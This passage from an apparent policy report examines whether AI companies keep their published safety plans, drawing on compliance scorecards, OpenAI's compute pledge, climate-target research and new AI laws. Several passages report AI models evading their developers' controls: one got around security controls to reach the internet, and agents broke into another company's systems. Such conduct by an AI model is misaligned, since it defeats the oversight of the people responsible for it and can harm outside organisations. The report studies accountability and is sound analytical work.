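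OpenAI delayed work again in September. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic's delay came at the end of November, more than three months after OpenAI's first. Each company cited its own models and safeguards, and neither presented its delay as a response to the other's.

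OpenAI's leaders also did not answer Anthropic's November announcement with a delay of their own, according to Lotz. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants to limit that process by law. Only a few days have passed since his announcement, so a rival could still match the delay before Anthropic resumes training in January.

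These delays are poor evidence that companies coordinate, but they count against the bleakest version of the game. In either version, a company that expects to hold back alone gets nothing by it, so it should never hold back, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both did. The game leaves out the damage an unsafe model can do to its developer. After its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI had reason to fix its monitoring whatever its rivals did. A short delay may also hurt a company much less than staying out of the race altogether.

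Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a frontier safety policy. OpenAI's conduct is a partial counterexample. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did restrict its work on Astra for that reason. But it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks because of the break-in, and the whole slowdown was probably too short to prove Karnofsky wrong.

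### Binding plans and visible ones

Amodei's proposals suggest that a company will accept much more restriction if its rivals have to accept it too. He wants a waiting period before developers can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. According to Nolan, he suggests this might last 60 to 90 days if it applied to the whole industry, while Anthropic is trying 14 days by itself. The gap may partly reflect caution about an untested idea, but it is also what one would expect if a company could tolerate only a short delay by itself.

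A visible plan may therefore be enough for short delays and cheap safeguards, because companies have their own reasons to adopt them and mainly need to know what others are doing. Long delays look more like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company needs some assurance that its rivals will lose something by going ahead. A penalty can provide that assurance. If a company loses 1.5 whenever it proceeds, proceeding alone is worth 3.5 instead of 5, and an open race is worth 0.5 instead of 2. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, so a believable plan matters again. With a penalty above 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so companies no longer need to believe each other's plans.

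OpenAI took a similar position in October, saying that pacing would require companies to act collectively and governments to "shift incentives" and help with monitoring. A binding promise by one company would not replace these measures. It might persuade a rival to hold back in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to hold back if the other does, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would go ahead anyway. Mowshowitz can therefore be right that Anthropic damaged trust by dropping its promise, even if Karnofsky is right that keeping it would not have stopped the race.

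Monitoring matters whether or not a plan is binding. A rival can read that Anthropic has postponed pretraining until January, but can't see what Anthropic's computers are doing until then. Embedded evaluators could check, and a rival would have more reason to trust their word than a clause in Anthropic's policy, if Anthropic lets them report what they find.

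## How often companies keep what they publish

An AI company's record of keeping promises is evidence of whether it will follow its safety plan. Several groups have scored the companies, but mostly on what they disclose or write down, because outsiders seldom see what the companies do. The clearest figures on kept promises come from corporate climate targets, which set a date and a number of tonnes of emissions.

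### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items based on the original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence that it had done what each item described, using documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 76 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest.

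The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 items out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

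The results also varied greatly by subject:

| What companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 companies |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | Average score 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34% |
| Protect model weights | Average score 17% |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 companies |
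| Test for every danger the commitments list | 2 of 16 companies |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 companies |

Companies did best on the promises that were easy to keep. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, and every company got credit for joining a forum because all 16 belonged to the same US government consortium. Half of the companies made no image or audio models, so most of that half passed the items on marking such content without doing anything. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any of the eight commitments.

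The low score for protecting weights, on which eleven companies got zero, is harder to interpret because companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven commitments privately and still scored badly on them. Points could also be too easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores therefore measure disclosure, and they can't show whether a company would have behaved differently had it promised nothing.

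### The Seoul promise to publish a policy

Companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a policy on severe risks, and this promise is easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that by the 10 February 2025 deadline, ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to do at least part of what they had agreed to.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published policies, a compliance rate of 60 per cent. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing similar. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no policy in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

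Besides publishing a document, which was the easy part of the agreement, the companies promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate for that promise, because each company decides what counts as sufficient. Four of the leading signatories have since weakened their own pledges to pause.

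A published policy may not yet be in operation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic's and Meta's policies as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own answer to the institute's survey.

### What the gradings grade

Two newer gradings look at more than whether a policy exists. SaferAI published the full version of its scores in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and the Future of Life Institute's index followed in July 2026. Anthropic came first in both, as it had in the Midas Project's tracker, but each grader measured something different.

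| | The Midas Project | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Whether companies did what they agreed at Seoul | The wording of published policies | Safety practices in general, with policies as one of six areas |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Highest result | B− | 34% | C+ |
| Lowest result | F (six companies) | 8% (Cohere) | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

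SaferAI drew its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score among the twelve companies was 18 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best clause any of the twelve had written on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to the science being young.

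The scores depend heavily on how firmly a company words its promises, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will". Partly for this reason, Google DeepMind, at 20 per cent, finished just behind Meta. Another tracker, which also counts research and other documents, put Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the third-placed policy, from the Emirati company G42.

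SaferAI also warns that it assessed whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is good or whether the company follows it, so it gave xAI no score for keeping its word. It cites xAI as an example. The company had committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. xAI's draft policy had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final policy, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

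Stelling and colleagues conclude that current policies may be better understood as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. This only partly supports reading the plans as learning exercises, because vague wording makes it hard to show that a threshold was in the wrong place, just as it makes a breach hard to prove.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are even less like a compliance rate. Seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew and weighted each item as they thought right. The 37 items include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on both. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D− for safety policies, largely because of the Chinese regulations they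 work under, although neither had published a policy.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power that AI researchers need for almost any experiment. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

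Six people familiar with the work of Leike's team at OpenAI told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed computing allocations every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

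One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The differences are large, and they grow as OpenAI's computing capacity grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. Twenty units a year would be 20 per cent of its capacity at the start but 2.5 per cent three years later, when it had 800 units. Five units a year would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

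The share that the New Yorker reported would almost exactly fit the last of these readings, under which the pledge would not be overdue because the four years end in July 2027. But if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it would probably not have disbanded the team in the first, unless it planned to give the work to someone else. It seems more likely that OpenAI abandoned the pledge and that the loose wording made this hard to prove.

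OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike in public. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They also argued for rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. That might have been a good reason to revise the pledge openly, but Kahn reports nothing from them about the 20 per cent.

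### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google was about timing. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke promises the company had made to the White House and at Seoul. A week later Google published a six-page model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and found its late release worrying too.

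According to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI, the first card did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them, and published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of a "failure to honour" its international commitments.

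Google rejected the charge both times. In April a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that it was reneging was "inaccurate", and the company said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version of the model. In August Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

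Google and its critics were partly arguing about different promises. In August, Google mostly addressed whether it had tested the model, while its critics wanted to know when it would publish the results. The public could use the model in March, but Google labelled that version experimental and tied the full report to a later, final one. PauseAI, which considers the March and April versions essentially the same, accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of its commitment. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment clearly and set a timetable for future reports, which suggests that the existing promise left both unclear.

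Google can therefore fairly argue that it did not break a specific rule. Its defence is weaker against the complaint that people used the model for almost a month without a safety report, since such reports are meant to inform people about the model they are using.

Other developers had similar disputes that year. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, according to Fortune, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples, but "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, an improved GPT-4 probably counts. If it means the day of release, a company can exempt any model weaker than the best one already on sale.

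### What happened to 1,041 climate targets

Companies have also published voluntary targets for cutting their carbon emissions, many of them due in 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms with targets due that year. They counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of the firm's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

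Of these firms, 633 met their target and 88 failed. The other 320 had not disclosed the outcome of their 2020 targets by 2021. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when the year arrived, and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

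The success rate depends on how one counts the firms that stopped reporting on their targets. It is 88 per cent if they are left out and 61 per cent if they count as failures. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of them from emissions they had disclosed, and found that 63 per cent would have missed their targets. If that held for all 320 such firms, about 72 per cent of the whole sample would have succeeded. Some of the firms had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, so they did not always stop reporting to hide failure. The pandemic explains little of the drop in reporting, because only 15 per cent of these targets disappeared in 2020.

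Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on a firm's share price, the tone of its environmental news coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders, except that one rating agency gave lower scores to firms that missed unambitious targets. Announcing a target, however, had brought better coverage and better ratings. Firms were therefore rewarded for announcing targets but barely penalized for missing them, which is the weakness that Kydland and Prescott would have predicted in a promise nobody enforces.

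The press covered only three of the 88 failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, which most of the others had not. Around the time of the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by about 6 per cent and shares in FedEx by about 4 per cent, after allowing for the wider market. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that companies that admit a failure are the most likely to suffer for it. Anthropic runs this risk by grading its own Roadmap in public, while a company can avoid it by letting its goals lapse quietly.

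Companies under more pressure do not necessarily keep more promises, either. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34 per cent of firms let their target disappear, against 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms are more inclined to drop a target when missing it would be more embarrassing, though the countries differ in many other ways. AI companies can also revise a pledge before it falls due, as Anthropic did with its promise to define ASL-4.

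It is harder to catch an AI company breaking a safety promise than to catch a company missing a climate target. Everyone measures emissions in tonnes, but protection against a stolen or misused model has no such unit. A climate target also comes due on a fixed date, while many safety clauses apply only if a model reaches some level of ability. Without closer outside scrutiny, there is therefore little reason to expect AI companies to keep their promises more often than companies have met their climate targets.

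### What a compliance rate leaves out

A compliance rate is most informative about simple promises to publish something by a certain date. Eight Seoul signatories had no suitable policy at the end of 2025, although twelve others did, and those eight had failed to keep their promise under any reading of its wording.

For other promises, the rate depends on how demanding they are. Suppose one company publishes ten clauses saying that it "may consider" various safeguards, and keeps all ten. Another promises ten specific safeguards and delivers eight. The second company has the lower rate, but it made its models safer, while the first may have done nothing. If customers and journalists compared only the rates, the second company would learn to write vague clauses too. However, a low rate does not prove that a company was ambitious. In the climate study, the firms that missed their targets had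 not set more demanding ones than the firms that met them.

Conditional promises also distort the rate. Suppose twenty companies each promise to halt development if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Nineteen never build such a model, and the twentieth builds one and continues development. Ninety-five per cent of the companies have kept their promise, even though the only one that had to act on it did not. A fair count would include only the clauses whose conditions had been met. For pledges to halt development, that leaves too few cases to calculate a rate, and in the clearest of them, OpenAI's handling of Astra, it is still arguable whether the company did what its framework required.

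## Whether writing plans down helps organisations learn

People who see a safety plan as a draft care more about whether the company learns by writing, testing and revising it than about whether the company sticks to it. Researchers have studied this kind of learning in start-ups, military units, hospitals and laboratories. They have found little evidence that writing a plan teaches an organisation much by itself. People learn more reliably when they compare results with their expectations soon afterwards and without fear of punishment.

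### Two kinds of learning

Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, says an organisation learns when it finds and corrects its errors. He and Donald Schön distinguished two ways of doing this. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects its actions without questioning the instructions behind them. Argyris compares this to a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heating on or off to hold that temperature. In double-loop learning, the organisation also revises its aims and assumptions, as if the thermostat could check whether 68 was the right setting.

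Anthropic has made both single-loop and double-loop changes. When it found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, it decided to track compliance better, which is single-loop learning. When it dropped its pause commitment in 2026, it gave up the aim of holding back unsafe models whatever its rivals did, which was a double-loop change. The term describes how deep a change goes, not whether it is wise, since a company may question an aim because it was mistaken or because it has become inconvenient.

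Argyris also distinguished the theory people say they follow, their "espoused theory", from the one that governs their behaviour, their "theory-in-use". In the organisations he and Schön studied, people had very similar theories-in-use. They tried to stay in control, to win and to avoid losing. People who behave this way can fix routine mistakes, but they tend to hide mistakes that threaten somebody.

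One of his cases is a large newspaper whose senior managers competed bitterly. Most insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they got both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. The managers who had most opposed discussing the rivalry admitted that it had become even harder to deal with.

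According to Argyris, organisations usually correct an error if the people involved know about it and correcting it poses little threat to anyone. They may also correct a threatening error if hiding it would be more threatening. His account fits the pressure Holden Karnofsky described feeling at Anthropic to conclude that its models were below the higher thresholds, since the opposite finding could have stopped the company's work. But Argyris relied on case studies, and he admitted that nobody had done the research needed to recommend a remedy.

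### Planning as learning at Shell

Arie de Geus, who ran corporate planning at the oil company Shell, wrote "Planning as Learning" for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1988. Its central claim, quoted in Leanpub's *Planning*, is that the real purpose of planning is "not to make plans but to change the microcosm", meaning decision-makers' picture of the world.

In 1972, the year before the Arab oil embargo, Shell's planners showed managers scenarios in which oil supplies were disrupted, but the managers didn't take them seriously. Pierre Wack, who helped develop Shell's scenarios, concluded that planners should stop looking for the single right projection and accept uncertainty as a permanent feature of business (Wack, 1985). He also concluded that scenarios were useless unless they changed how managers saw their situation.

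The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* describes what Shell did differently in 1985, when oil cost $28 a barrel and the price was rising. Shell's planners asked top managers to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16. The managers were to discuss what governments, competitors and Shell itself would do, not whether the price would fall. Shell then assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price had dropped to $10. Other companies announced mass layoffs, while Shell announced two new fields in the North Sea.

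De Geus (1990), in *Stockton Lecture*, said that a board can spend hours discussing whether something will happen without reaching a conclusion, and that it starts to prepare only when it asks what it would do if the thing happened. By his account, Shell usually took 18 months to act on a major change after noticing it, and sometimes five years or more. It acted about three times as fast when managers explored their options before, and separately from, making the decision.

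A company that writes an if-then commitment is answering the kind of question de Geus asked. It can decide what it would do about a model that could help build a weapon without first settling whether its next model will be able to. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a small exercise of this type, about a model heading for the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's response to Astra in 2026 partly resembled it, though it is not known whether the exercise influenced the response. The same doubt applies to Shell, because the story comes from the man who ran the planning and nobody can know how Shell would have fared without the exercise.

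Shell also tried to spread these methods, with a disappointing result. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, an essay on de Geus's website, describes a group of internal consultants who worked with about 40 of Shell's companies and business units over four years. For each review, they interviewed 15 to 25 people in private, often starting by asking which three questions they would put to the oracle at Delphi. From the answers, the consultants identified "axioms", beliefs that everyone in the unit held and nobody questioned. One was that Shell was good only at big business, which ruled out anything that had to start small. Like RAND's search for unstated assumptions, the interviews revealed beliefs that a written plan would probably have omitted.

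The reviews were so popular that top management worried the units were relying too much on the consultants. Many reviews led to difficult decisions, which managers carried out. Yet when Shell checked two or three years later, it found no trace of the new methods in how managers approached problems, even in units where the review had gone well.

Anthropic's staff now ask how they would explain a weaker safeguard in the next Risk Report, but this habit could fade as Shell's methods did, because it is recent and some of the people who started it will eventually leave. It has a better chance of lasting than Shell's methods had because Anthropic is required to keep publishing the reports, while no rule obliged Shell's units to repeat the exercise.

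### Business plans and new firms

New firms provide hundreds of comparable cases, which AI companies can't. Frédéric Delmar and Scott Shane followed 223 ventures that a random sample of Swedish founders started in the first nine months of 1998. They concluded in 2003 that founders who planned were less likely to give up and developed their products faster. *Data replication and extension* (Honig and Samuelsson, 2014) re-examined the question with 623 ventures followed until 2010, and criticised the earlier paper. Delmar (2015) replied in *A Response to Honig and Samuelsson (2014)* that most of their claims were incorrect.

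In *Institutional forces and the written business plan* (2004), Benson Honig and Tomas Karlsson followed 396 Swedish founders for two years. Founders were more likely to write a formal plan if they had contacted a business-support agency or worked in manufacturing, where plans were customary. Those who wrote one were no more likely to make a profit than those who didn't. Honig and Karlsson concluded that the plans were largely ceremonial, a way of looking respectable to outsiders.

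That conclusion has held up only in part. In *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan*, Hopp, Greene and colleagues (2018) had three groups of doctoral students repeat the analysis from the raw data. Honig and Karlsson were co-authors. No group reproduced all the findings about who writes plans, and only one group's main analysis showed a clear effect of contact with an agency. All three groups found that founders with a formal plan were more likely to stay in business, and none found an effect on profit.

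"Stay in business" overstates the result, because a venture counted as surviving if its founder was still trying to start it. Hopp and colleagues therefore say that plans led only to persistence. Persistence doesn't clearly support the learning view, since a founder who drops a hopeless idea after six months may have learned more than one who pursues it for two years. It can also come from the escalation of commitment that Staw found in his experiment.

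The best evidence that plans help comes from *Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?* (Greene and Hopp, 2017), which used data on 1,088 founders, about a quarter of whom had written a formal plan. Founders who needed outside money were 19 percentage points more likely to write one, and better educated founders also planned more, so Greene and Hopp compared planners with similar founders who hadn't planned. The planners were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to reach viability, defined as revenue exceeding expenses, including managers' salaries, in six months out of twelve. That is a large difference, since only 22 per cent of all the founders reached viability.

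Their method can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as the quality of the business idea. But to account for the whole result, an unmeasured difference would have to raise the odds of planning and the odds of succeeding by more than 90 per cent each.

Jan Brinckmann, Dietmar Grichnik and Diana Kapsa reached a similar conclusion in *Should Entrepreneurs Plan or Just Storm the Castle?* (2010), which combined the results of 46 earlier studies. Planning helped small firms on average, but helped new firms less than established ones. Greene and Hopp put the effect of planning in new ventures at 13 percentage points. New firms have less experience to plan from, as does an AI company planning for models that don't yet exist.

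These figures don't show that founders learned anything from their plans, because a plan might help by impressing a lender or keeping a founder motivated. In *Judging a business by its cover*, Karlsson and Honig followed six companies for five years. Founders who had written a plan rarely looked at it again and never updated it. Organisational researchers call this loose coupling, meaning that a plan exists but doesn't guide the work.

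Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and reorganised real work around it, so the policy is not loosely coupled in the way those founders' plans were. Even so, the company's practice has sometimes differed from the text, as when it replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy. OpenAI's new monitoring likewise went beyond its framework in 2026. This is better than having a plan nobody follows, but either document would have misled readers about what the company was doing.

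Planning can also make people more confident without making them better informed. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports research in which founders who planned for twelve months came to see their business environment as less uncertain, felt more able to run their firms and raised their sales projections. Some of that confidence may have been justified. But if an AI company's staff became equally confident in their safeguards just by writing about them, they would see less reason to test them.

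### Comparing the plan with what happened

The evidence that organisations learn from reviewing events is stronger than the evidence that they learn from writing plans. In an after-action review, which the US Army made famous, the people who took part in an exercise discuss what they meant to happen, what happened, why the two differed and what to do next time. A written plan helps them answer the first question, because people who already know the outcome easily misremember what they expected.

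Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with 2,136 participants, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If performance follows a bell curve, the average participant who had a debrief did better than about 75 per cent of those who had none. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies found a slightly larger effect of 0.79, which corresponds to about 79 per cent.

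These are large effects for something an organisation can do in an hour, but they were measured mostly in training, where people soon repeat a similar task and can see how they did. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also included only reviews meant to help people improve, not to judge them, so their result may not apply to a review that could block someone's promotion or a company's product launch.

The kind of goal matters too. Gerard Seijts and Gary Latham distinguish performance goals, which are results to reach, from learning goals, which are to find ways of reaching those results. In *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (2004), they and two colleagues had 170 students run a simulated mobile-phone company. Students told to find a set number of strategies for raising their market share ended up with a larger share than students told to reach a set market share. The second group had concentrated on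 the target before they understood the business. In 1996, Latham and Dawn Winters had found that performance goals worked better on simple tasks that people already knew how to do.

This gives a second explanation for Anthropic's trouble with its higher security levels. Karnofsky recommended more achievable goals, but Seijts and Latham's work suggests that a company could keep a demanding standard and give its staff a different task, such as finding and testing five ways to meet part of it. Anthropic's preliminary study of extreme security practices was a goal of this type, and it was among the goals the company postponed.

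Learning goals have a drawback when other people bear the risk. The students lost nothing by exploring, but a company that has promised only to look for better protection can keep releasing models while it looks. It still needs a rule about what it may do in the meantime.

### Scientists who publish their plans first

Scientists have tried a more formal way of learning from plans, called preregistration. They publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data. They may depart from the plan for a good reason, but they are supposed to report the change. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation that someone thought of afterwards.

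Research on business plans shows why this is needed. Hopp and colleagues reran the analysis with every combination of background variables, about 131,000 versions. In the data from Honig and Karlsson's original study, the effect of planning on survival was statistically significant in 71 per cent of the versions. A researcher who chose a version after seeing the results could have reported that planning helps businesses survive, or that the evidence is inconclusive, and defended either choice.

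Preregistration works only if people disclose their departures, and often they don't. Aline Claesen, Sara Gomes and colleagues checked 27 studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a badge for preregistration between 2015 and 2017. They gave the results in *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021):

| How the published article compared with the plan | Studies |
|---|---|
| No departures | 2 |
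| Departures, all disclosed | 1 |
| Departures, some disclosed | 15 |
| Departures, none disclosed | 9 |

In 24 of the 27 studies, a reader who trusted the article would have been wrong about how closely the researchers had followed their plan. The sample is small, and many of the departures may have been harmless. But these researchers had volunteered for the badge and knew that anyone could look up their plan.

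Medical researchers have a similar record. In a study published in 2019, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 clinical trials in five leading journals against the outcomes the researchers had said they would measure. They found discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction in 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

Nobody has done the same count for AI safety policies. It would be worth doing, because Anthropic was late to admit that it had dropped its promise to define ASL-4. A change log is useful, but someone outside the company still has to compare the old and new texts line by line.

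A published plan may also do little to change what researchers find. In *Preregistration in Practice* (2023), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but reported positive results about as often, so it isn't clear that the plans stopped researchers from favouring the results they wanted.

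A stricter format, the registered report, seems to do more. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) that 44 per cent of 71 registered reports confirmed their first hypothesis, against 96 per cent of 152 ordinary articles. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt, which would explain some of the gap. Still, we would expect such a gap if researchers report failures more readily once an outsider has reviewed the plan and can no longer reject the study because of its result.

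An AI company could borrow this arrangement. Before testing a model, it would agree with an outside evaluator on which tests to run, what result would count as crossing a threshold, and what the company would publish. Anthropic stopped naming tests in its policy because they went out of date too quickly. Choosing the tests a few weeks before each model's evaluation would largely avoid that problem, and the company could still change them if it disclosed the change.

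### Which conditions AI companies meet

Companies learn fastest where results come quickly. Govindarajan and Trimble, who write about innovation in business, point out that Toyota's factory workers learn from small experiments partly because these are "inexpensive, quick and unambiguous". Anthropic's attacks on its own filters come close to this, since an attack either gets the forbidden answer or doesn't. So do OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could break into real software. Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology, by contrast, was slow and inconclusive. Testing more often doesn't necessarily help, since Anthropic found that frequent rounds left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

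When results come slowly, people can still write down what they expect. A column in Business Standard argues that people's intuitive predictions improve only with immediate feedback, which managers seldom get, so managers have to record their predictions and review them later. Anthropic based its November finding about its AI research threshold partly on unpublished forecasts for future models. It could give dated forecasts to an outside evaluator now and release them once the models are out. Readers could then see whether the company's forecasts are reliable enough to trust next time.

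Reviews also need to be scheduled in advance. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates, but the founders Karlsson and Honig observed could also update their plans and never did. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. OpenAI had instead planned to update its framework as its models approached the Critical level, and Astra reached that level before the update was ready.

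It is harder to say how safe AI companies make it for people to admit mistakes. strategy+business, a management magazine, sums up Argyris's advice as creating places "where it is safe to tell the truth". Anthropic has published several of its own lapses and lets employees report suspected breaches. But publication makes an error more expensive to admit. FedEx and Kraft Heinz may be examples, since their shares fell after they admitted missing climate targets.

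Publication can also make an error more dangerous to hide, if someone can find it. This is Argyris's exception, and it may explain why Anthropic was franker with investors than in its public Risk Report. The August report suggests another way to protect candour. Anthropic's staff could write frankly in the private version for a few readers, and the public still learned that something was missing because METR was one of those readers.

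### Learning without repeated trials

In most of this research, people could fail and try again. Forty per cent of Greene and Hopp's founders gave up on their ventures, with little harm to anyone else. An AI company can't learn the chance of a catastrophe that way, because a short record without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. To rule out a risk of 1 per cent per release with the usual 95 per cent confidence, it would need 299 releases without a catastrophe. That calculation also assumes that every model carries the same risk, although each is more capable than the last.

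Companies therefore have to learn from smaller failures and from rehearsal. OpenAI learned from the July 2026 break-in, rather than from a worse escape, that its assumptions about isolating agents were false. Shell's managers rehearsed in 1985 and found out how unprepared they were for cheap oil before the price fell. The nearest equivalent in the AI plans is the safety drill, which OpenAI has since played down in favour of adversarial testing. Such testing can find weaknesses in a model but is less likely to show whether managers know who is allowed to shut it down outside working hours.

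Even a company that reviews its plan honestly and on time will learn about some risks faster than others. It can find out within days whether a new jailbreak gets past its filters, but it may go years without knowing whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its models or whether a model would sabotage its research. If it revises its plan only in response to evidence, its rules on jailbreaks will keep improving while its rules on theft and sabotage stay much as they were first written, even if those risks are greater.

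## What happens when the law enforces a company's own plan

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and review it at least once a year. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a code of practice with the same basic duties. California and New York let each company decide most of what goes in its plan, so a company that writes a demanding plan takes on more legal duties than one that writes a weak plan.

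### What the rules require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to fine since August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | A framework for catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries where needed, while the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
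| Must it follow its own text? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| How it may change the text | It publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Much the same | It records the changes and sends the new version to the AI Office within five working days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

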